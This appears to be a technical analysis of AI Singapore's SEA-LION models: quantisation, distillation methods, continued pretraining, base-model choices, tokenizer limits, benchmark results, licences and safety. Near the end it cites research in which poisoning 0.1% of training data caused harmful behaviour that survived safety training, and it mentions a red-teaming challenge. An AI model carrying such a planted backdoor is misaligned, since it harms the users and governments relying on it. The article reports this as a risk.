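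Alibaba Cloud advertises the model as able to run on a laptop with 32GB of memory. This requires quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At the usual 16 bits, the model's 33 billion parameters take up 66GB. At 8 bits they take up 33GB, which is more than the laptop has, and at 4 bits about 16.5GB. AI Singapore offers both the 8-bit and 4-bit versions, but only the 4-bit one would fit in the laptop's memory. Alibaba Cloud says that compression involves no "significant performance trade-offs", but gives no scores.

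The compressed Gemma version needs even less memory. AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-GGUF* (2025) lists 16GB as enough, while Google DeepMind's figure is 32GB. At exactly 4 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5GB, so a 16GB laptop would have little memory left for the conversation and the operating system. AI Singapore's download list, *SEA-LION v4*, also includes 4-bit and 8-bit formats for particular hardware, such as Nvidia's NVFP4. The chip maker Qualcomm distributes a copy of the version 3.5 8B model, with mostly 4-bit weights, for use directly on devices.

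### Instruction tuning without continued pretraining

AI Singapore built the smaller models in version 4 without continued pretraining. It fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's model for text and images, on about 9 million pairs, nearly all text, and then used model merging.

Text-only tuning could have damaged the models' ability to interpret images. AI Singapore therefore compared them with Alibaba's originals on Southeast Asian examples from four image collections, three with multiple-choice questions and one with captions. It reports that the models kept their ability. This is reassuring, but it isn't evidence that they gained new visual knowledge of the region, since a model is unlikely to learn what a Burmese dish looks like from text alone.

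AI Singapore post-trained the Gemma 3 4B version on about 6.7 million pairs, according to its *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-4B-VL* (2026). Some of these pairs were for tool calling, in which the model writes a structured request, such as for a search or a calculation, that another program carries out. AI Singapore also experimented with having the model read Thai, Chinese and English text in images.

The version based on Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, used about 6.4 million pairs, again including examples of tool calling. For this model AI Singapore also released the post-training data and the code and data for its tests, so others can check or repeat that part of the work. Its download page on Ollama, a program for running models locally, has a "thinking" tag, but AI Singapore's list of version 4 models doesn't include a separate reasoning version of Apertus.

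### Version 4.5 learns from a larger model

For the main version 4.5 model, AI Singapore replaced ordinary instruction tuning with distillation. The student (the model being trained) was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, an older but much larger model from the same family. Both processed SEA-Instruct-2602, AI Singapore's collection of regional instruction data.

In ordinary instruction tuning, only the next token of the example answer counts as correct. AI Singapore instead used "logit distillation", which trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into these probabilities. After *Saya makan*, "I eat", for example, the teacher may give *nasi*, "rice", the highest probability, but *roti*, "bread", a fairly high one too. Each position in the text therefore provides more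 information than a single correct word would. AI Singapore then merged models after distillation. Montalan says the team also distilled the small version 4.5 model, based on Gemma 4 E2B, from a stronger one.

The 27B model inherits Qwen3.6's thinking mode and image input. Qwen3.6 dropped the short command that let Qwen3 users turn thinking off within a message, so users have to change the setting in the template. One reason to turn thinking off is speed. AI Singapore measured about 70 tokens per second on an Nvidia H200 chip and 49 on an H100, so a thousand tokens of reasoning delay the answer by 14 to 20 seconds.

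All the code examples on the model card turn thinking off, including those for tool calling. In one, a user asks in Malay for a four-room flat under $500,000 near Tampines, a district of Singapore, and for the monthly loan payment. The "final answer" shown is just "Tampines", "4-room" and "500000". These are the search terms for the housing tool, so the example program probably failed to recognise the model's tool call and printed it as the answer.

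### Version 4.8 and on-policy distillation

Version 4.8 brought back continued pretraining, with different material. Its base models, from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks and use only a few of them for each token. The 30B model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, and the 120B model about 12 billion.

AI Singapore trained the smaller model on 150 billion tokens and the larger on 33.5 billion. Ordinary web text no longer dominated the mix. Regional instruction data in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese had the highest sampling weight, 10 for each language. Each dataset of code, mathematics or reasoning had a weight of 2.5. Most sets of translation pairs had a weight of 2, and the team used them in both directions, such as Thai to English and English to Thai. The mix included no dedicated Filipino text.

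The team also skipped the final lowering of the learning rate used in version 3 because it wanted the weights to stay easy to change in post-training. Training on 32 H200 chips took about 114 hours for the 30B model (roughly 3,700 chip-hours) and 187 hours for the 120B model (roughly 6,000 chip-hours).

The team then combined ordinary instruction tuning with on-policy distillation in a single run. "Policy" here means the student's current way of answering, and the method is on-policy because the student trains on its own answers. In the distillation used for many other models, the student learns from texts that people or a teacher model wrote in advance. It therefore gets little practice in continuing from its own mistakes. If it starts a Thai answer badly in actual use, it is in a situation that its training texts hardly covered. On-policy distillation addresses this problem in four steps:

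1. The student receives a request or a task, which may involve several turns or the use of tools, and writes an answer.
2. The system records the exact tokens of that answer.
3. The teacher, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion parameters, reads the same answer. At each position it computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. It does not write an answer of its own.
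4. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the updated student answers the next requests.

The measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position in the answer, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p_\theta(v)$ is the student's probability for the token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. The result is zero if the two agree on every token. AI Singapore uses only the tokens that the teacher ranks highest, which reduces the amount of data to send.

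Suppose the student has written *Saya makan*, and only three continuations are possible: *nasi*, *roti* and the English word *rice*, which doesn't belong in an Indonesian sentence.

| | *nasi* | *roti* | *rice* | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | – |
| Student before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Student after training | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Before training, the three terms of the sum are −0.17, −0.04 and +0.54. The positive term comes from *rice*, to which the student gives six times the teacher's probability. This is typical of reverse KL, which penalises a student most for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Forward KL swaps the roles of $p_\theta$ and $q$, and mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that the teacher rates highly. A student that almost always wrote *nasi* and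 almost never *roti* would do badly on forward KL but fairly well on reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore suits a student that is too small to reproduce everything the teacher might write and needs only one good way to answer, though it can make the answers less varied.

In practice the steps overlapped. Up to about 3,000 automated tasks ran at once, all using the same student, while training continued on answers already recorded. An answer could therefore come from a slightly older version of the student, so the team excluded tokens more than 32 versions old. For the 30B model, the run started with 48 chips for the teacher, 16 for training and 8 for generating answers, and finished in 12 hours. The larger model took 24 hours on 112 chips. The team then merged each model with one of Nvidia's finished models of the same size.

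The method is limited by how well the teacher model can judge answers in each language. A teacher that is weak in Burmese cannot reliably correct a student model's Burmese, however many answers it evaluates. Much of the regional knowledge therefore had to come from the earlier continued pretraining and from the supervised examples, which the team divided equally among its languages.

### The changing role of continued pretraining

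The table compares the models by the six-operations rule, counting only active parameters for version 4.8. The estimates are rough, but the differences between them are large.

| Model | Continued pretraining, tokens | Operations (× 10²¹) | Main post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 (8B) | 48 billion | 2.3 | about 150,000 pairs |
| Version 3 (Llama 8B) | 200 billion | 9.6 | 16.8 million pairs, alignment, merging |
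| Version 4 (Gemma 27B) | 500 billion | 81 | 10 million pairs, alignment |
| Version 4 (Qwen 32B) | 100 billion (disputed) | 19 | 8 million pairs |
| Version 4 (4B and 8B models) | none | 0 | 6.4 to 9 million pairs |
| Version 4.5 (27B) | none | 0 | distillation, merging |
| Version 4.8 (30B) | 150 billion | 2.7 | instruction tuning with on-policy distillation, merging |
| Version 4.8 (120B) | 33.5 billion | 2.4 | the same |

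AI Singapore's use of continued pretraining peaked with Gemma 3, stopped, and then resumed with Nemotron, using about as much compute as version 2. The clearest reason for doing less of it is that newer base models were already trained on much of the good public text, while instructions and a strong teacher model can still improve how they use what they learned. That reason is weaker for a language the base model has barely learned, which probably explains why AI Singapore resumed continued pretraining.

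The term "continued pretraining" also covers a different kind of training than it did in 2024. At this stage, version 2 was trained on documents, while version 4.8 was trained mostly on instructions, worked reasoning and translations, which would have counted as post-training data two years earlier. The two stages still differ mainly in scale and method, since continued pretraining uses billions of tokens prepared in advance and on-policy distillation uses answers the student model has just generated.

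It is harder to tell how much each stage contributes than it was for version 3, because AI Singapore compares the finished version 4.8 models with Nvidia's and doesn't compare the results of successive stages. But it also released both models as they stood after continued pretraining. Other researchers could give the 30B one and Nvidia's plain 30B model the same post-training and compare the results, which would show whether training on the 150 billion extra tokens helped enough to justify doing it. The same question will arise for version 5, which LLM Reference dates to November 2026 and lists with base models from the Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma families.

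## The choice of base model and the limits it sets

Since 2024 AI Singapore has adapted models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Nvidia and the Swiss team behind Apertus. Each model came with a tokenizer, a licence and training data that AI Singapore did not choose.

### The stated reasons

Most of the published reasons for choosing a base model come from the companies that supplied the models. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, the team chose Gemma 2 for its vocabulary, its multilingual ability and its performance for its size. It picked the 9B version because much of the region lacks the computers to run larger ones. William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, says there that Gemma's tokenizer suits the region's languages better than other models' tokenizers. AI Singapore's own tests for version 3 support the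 choice. Before any regional training, Gemma 2 9B averaged about six points higher on SEA-HELM than Llama 3.1 8B.

Google DeepMind lists image input, a long context window, broad language coverage and built-in function calling (also known as tool calling) as features of Gemma 3. The SEA-LION team thought the 27-billion-parameter model would be capable yet still efficient to train. It also tested the tokenizer on Southeast Asian text and decided not to change it.

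Alibaba Cloud recommends Qwen3 for its 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text in 119 languages and dialects, and for the extra translation tasks in its post-training. The number of languages doesn't show how much text there was in each, so it is weak evidence about Lao or Burmese. In the same announcement, Leslie Teo praises the partnership but gives no technical reason for choosing Qwen. AI Singapore says only that the Nemotron models are strong, and doesn't compare them with other candidates.

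Alibaba Cloud also presents the tokenizer as an upgrade because it uses byte-pair encoding "instead of the earlier sentence-piece tokenizer". Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* adds that this helps with scripts such as Thai and Burmese. The contrast is mistaken, because SentencePiece is Google's open-source software for building tokenizers and byte-pair encoding is one of the methods it offers. AI Singapore had already used byte-pair encoding for version 1.

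Qwen's tokenizer builds tokens by joining bytes, the units in which computers store text, whereas SentencePiece normally starts from whole characters. A Thai or Burmese letter takes up three bytes. Starting from bytes guarantees that the model can read any script, but how compactly it encodes Thai depends on how much Thai text the developers included when they built the vocabulary. The change of tokenizer came with the choice of Qwen3, whose default tokenizer AI Singapore kept.

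### The reports that Alibaba replaced Meta

In November 2025 several news outlets reported that Singapore had dropped Meta's models for Alibaba's. The technology site TechNode wrote that the national programme had moved SEA-LION "off Meta's model family". Global Times' *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) described a major strategic shift, citing a statement from Alibaba that cited media reports. Two Chinese outlets traced the story to the South China Morning Post, but Huanqiu's *新加坡国家人工智能计划选择了中国开源AI模型* (2025) said SEA-LION had stopped using Meta's models, while Yicai Global (2025) reported only that an earlier version had been built on Llama. In July 2026 Ho (2026) repeated the stronger claim in the headline of *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, which continued "SEA-LION swaps Llama for Qwen".

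AI Singapore has moved away from Llama, but not to Qwen alone. Its last Llama-based models date from April 2025, and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has since supplied more of its base models than any other supplier. However, Gemma 3 replaced Llama in August 2025, three months before the Qwen announcement, and models based on Apertus, Gemma 4 and Nemotron came after that announcement. In early 2026 Mark Pereira told Thian that the team was expanding its "multi-architectural strategy", which is hard to reconcile with a switch to one supplier.

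AI Singapore has not explained why it stopped using Llama. According to Global Times, Alibaba attributed the change to Llama's poor performance in Indonesian, Thai and Malay. Alibaba competes with Meta, but its claim is consistent with Llama's lower starting score in the version 3 tests. Analysts in the same article cite Singapore's Chinese-speaking population, but that would not make a model better at Thai or Tamil. Size may also have been a reason, since the smallest model in Meta's next open series, Llama 4, had 109 billion parameters, far too many for the laptops on which AI Singapore wanted its models to run.

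### Dependence on foreign suppliers

AI Singapore can switch base models, but it still depends on another developer to supply one. In Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, a 2026 commentary, the economist David Lam contrasts SEA-LION with ILMU, a Malaysian model that the conglomerate YTL built from scratch. Lam accepts that adapting an open model is cheaper and gives access to the latest features. ILMU costs more, but it would be unaffected if the developers of open models changed their terms. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, warns more generally against relying on a few foreign models and vendors, though it concedes that Singapore need not build every leading model itself.

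A change of terms would matter most for future models. AI Singapore already has the weights of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 and could keep using them, but without access to their successors its models would soon fall behind. Using base models from five developers reduces this risk, but a single release can still depend heavily on one of them. For version 4.8, Nvidia supplied the base models, the chips, the training software, the teacher model and the finished models used for merging.

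Those who build on SEA-LION share this dependence. The Indonesian company GoTo based its Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION and added them to a voice assistant available to 38 million monthly users of its payment service, according to Google DeepMind.

The closest thing to a reply from AI Singapore is Teo's general advice to businesses in the talk that SCB 10X summarised. Teo recommended spreading bets and said "Partner globally, but control the core", where the core is an organisation's strategic capabilities and critical data. By that standard, AI Singapore controls its regional data and tests, but not the models it starts from.

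### The tokenizer limit

The clearest technical drawback of building on another developer's model appeared with version 4.8. AI Singapore found that the tokenizer of its 30B Nemotron model splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer does, presumably the one it built for version 1.

Continued pretraining for version 4.8 used sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, whereas post-training allowed 128,000. Tamil text now takes five times as many tokens as it did with the earlier tokenizer, so each sequence holds a fifth as much of it. If the earlier tokenizer needed two tokens for a typical Tamil word, 8,192 tokens would have covered about 4,100 words, compared with about 820 now. A 3,000-word article that once fitted into a single sequence would then have to be cut into four, and the model could not connect the beginning with the end. Writing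 an answer in Tamil also takes five times as many steps.

This tokenizer also makes token counts misleading, because a large count for Tamil may represent little text. Version 1's 10.2 billion tokens of Tamil would come to about 51 billion with this tokenizer, equal to a third of the 150-billion-token training run for the 30B model.

AI Singapore kept the tokenizer because replacing it would mean changing trained parts of the model. A model learns two lists of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, one to represent the token as input and one to predict it as output. A new Tamil token would have neither. The team could add tokens and train these numbers, perhaps starting from those of the smaller tokens they replace, but it left this for later. It suspects that without such a change, adding more text in these languages will bring diminishing returns.

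The inefficient tokenizer makes learning slower and more expensive, but the base model's prior knowledge of a language probably matters at least as much. In tests of version 4.8, Tamil improved more than any other language despite the tokenizer. Burmese remained the weakest language, although it isn't one of the three that AI Singapore singles out for the fivefold increase.

### What version 4.8 gained

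AI Singapore tested the models on an updated SEA-HELM in September 2026, running each model eight times. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven language scores.

| | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30B) | SEA-LION 4.8 (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | SEA-LION 4.8 (120B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.89 | 46.06 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |
| Burmese | 3.23 | 3.79 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
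| Filipino | 55.53 | 58.69 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 64.34 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 58.76 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 17.23 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 58.66 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 60.97 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |

By these figures the 120B model gained 14 points overall, and Tamil and Burmese account for more than 60% of that gain. The 30B model gained about 5 points. AI Singapore says the 30B model improved in all seven languages, but it scored slightly below Nemotron 3 Nano in Thai.

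Some of these scores conflict with AI Singapore's more detailed results, which break each language down into skills such as reasoning, conversation and safety. A language score should be the average of its skill scores, and for several models the two match to the second decimal. For the 120B models, they don't match in Filipino, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese. The SEA-LION model's averages in these four languages match scores that the language table gives to other models, so someone probably mixed up the rows.

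| 120B models | Published scores, Nvidia to SEA-LION | Gain | Average of the skill scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 66.92 to 71.01 | 4.1 | 60.73 to 66.92 | 6.2 |
| Malay | 68.66 to 73.25 | 4.6 | 62.09 to 68.66 | 6.6 |
| Thai | 56.61 to 68.66 | 12.1 | 58.66 to 62.60 | 3.9 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 to 70.36 | 15.1 | 60.97 to 64.86 | 3.9 |

If the skill scores are right, the large gains in Thai and Vietnamese shrink to about 4 points each, and the 30B model's Thai score is 4 points below Nano's instead of 0.3. The skill scores contain at least one error, since the Indonesian scores for conversation and for generating text are identical for all five models. In both sets of figures, the 120B SEA-LION model beats Nvidia's in every language, and by more than 30 points in Tamil.

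Part of the Tamil gain may come from learning the test's format. On Tamil understanding tasks, the score rose from 17.89 to 80.04 for the 120B model, and from 19.38 to 75.26 for the 30B model compared with Nano. SEA-HELM gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format, which probably also explains the low Tamil scores of Meta's Llama in the version 3 tests.

The 30B model's Burmese score of 10.61 comes almost entirely from following instructions (53.13) and generating text (18.97). It scored zero in language understanding, cultural knowledge and safety, which on this scale means it did no better than guessing. The 120B model scored above zero in every Burmese skill tested.

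The safety test measures whether a model detects culturally inappropriate requests and answers. The 120B model's score fell from 45.18 to 41.89 in Filipino and from 55.19 to 49.32 in Indonesian, but rose from zero to 65.55 in Tamil.

Without scores from the end of continued pretraining, it is unknown how much of the gains came from that stage, but the Filipino results hint that post-training contributed. Continued pretraining used no dedicated Filipino text, yet the 30B model gained 6.3 points over Nano in Filipino and only 0.5 in Indonesian, one of the most heavily weighted languages. AI Singapore attributes the Filipino gain to transfer from other languages and to better multilingual ability in general. But its post-training data included Filipino, which is a simpler explanation.

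### Who tests the models

Most claims about SEA-LION's rank come from the leaderboard of SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test suite. On 25 August 2025, AI Singapore said that the Gemma 3 version excelled among open models under 200 billion parameters. Google DeepMind puts it fourth of 55 models overall, and first in Tamil and Filipino. In November, Alibaba Cloud announced that the Qwen3 version ranked first among open models under the same limit, which excludes larger open models, including a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

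A team that designs a test can have an advantage without cheating, because it knows which skills count and what form the answers should take, and its training data are likely to reflect the same view of what matters. AI Singapore does involve native speakers in writing the tests, and it publishes the results for competing models.

The leaderboard also changes over time. By version 4.5, AI Singapore had replaced both GPT-4, which judged conversations, and GPT-3.5, which supplied the reference answers, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the judge now compares each model's answers with its own. AI Singapore has also added languages and tasks, so version 4.8's score of 63.44 cannot be compared with version 3's scores.

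*OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) adapts OLMo 2, an English model with public training data, using texts paired with their translations. The three researchers are outside the SEA-LION team but work at the National University of Singapore, which hosts AI Singapore. In a trial with 1-billion-parameter models, they compared five mixes of training text. Translation pairs alone gave an average score of 31.48, and ordinary text in the regional languages gave 23.43. Nearly all of that gap came from translation tests, a task for which the pairs train the model directly. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 44.09 and 43.28.

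Nguyen and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 34.7 billion tokens, which took 1,440 chip-hours and cost less than US$12,000. They report that it matches or beats existing regional models in translation and commonsense reasoning. This casts doubt on whether SEA-LION version 3 needed its much longer training, at least for those two skills. They did not test conversation or cultural knowledge, which are central to AI Singapore's case for a regional model. AI Singapore cites their work as a reason for including translation pairs in version 4.8.

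### Training data, licences and safety

Nguyen and colleagues mainly object that existing regional models are not truly open. Anyone can download the weights, but outsiders cannot inspect all the training data, including the base model's. They warn that someone could plant harmful material in that data, citing research in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data was enough to cause harmful behaviour that survived later safety training. Such poisoning would be a serious risk for a government using the model.

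AI Singapore's public datasets show only part of the regional data used to train SEA-LION, although Thian writes that they let people see what it was "fed with". AI Singapore describes them as subsets of a larger collection, and it cannot publish the data that Meta, Google or Alibaba used to train the base models. The Apertus version comes closest to full disclosure of training data, because the Swiss developers publicly documented theirs and AI Singapore released its own post-training data.

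The licences vary with the base model. AI Singapore's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT* lists the Gemma Community License, and the Gemma 3 version is under Google's Gemma terms. Like Meta's Llama licence, these prohibit certain uses and require anyone who distributes an adapted model to pass the restrictions on. For the Qwen3-32B version, AI Singapore lists Qwen's terms of service and usage policy. Version 4.5, built on Qwen3.6, has the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. IMDA's description of the whole family as "fully open-source" is therefore too generous, and a company that switches between SEA-LION models has to check the terms again.

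IMDA also calls the models "safety-tuned", but AI Singapore says in its notices for both the Gemma 2 version and version 4.5 that the model has "not been aligned for safety". Pereira argued to Thian that SEA-LION's fluency makes it harder to trick with harmful requests in regional languages, but AI Singapore says it did not test version 4.5 against such attacks. It offers SEA-Guard, a separate model that checks for unsafe content, which users have to add themselves.

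The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes IMDA's test of four models, including the Gemma 2 version of SEA-LION. In the in-person part, 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, looked for cultural stereotypes in everyday use. Such a test can reveal bias, but it doesn't show whether a model refuses dangerous requests.
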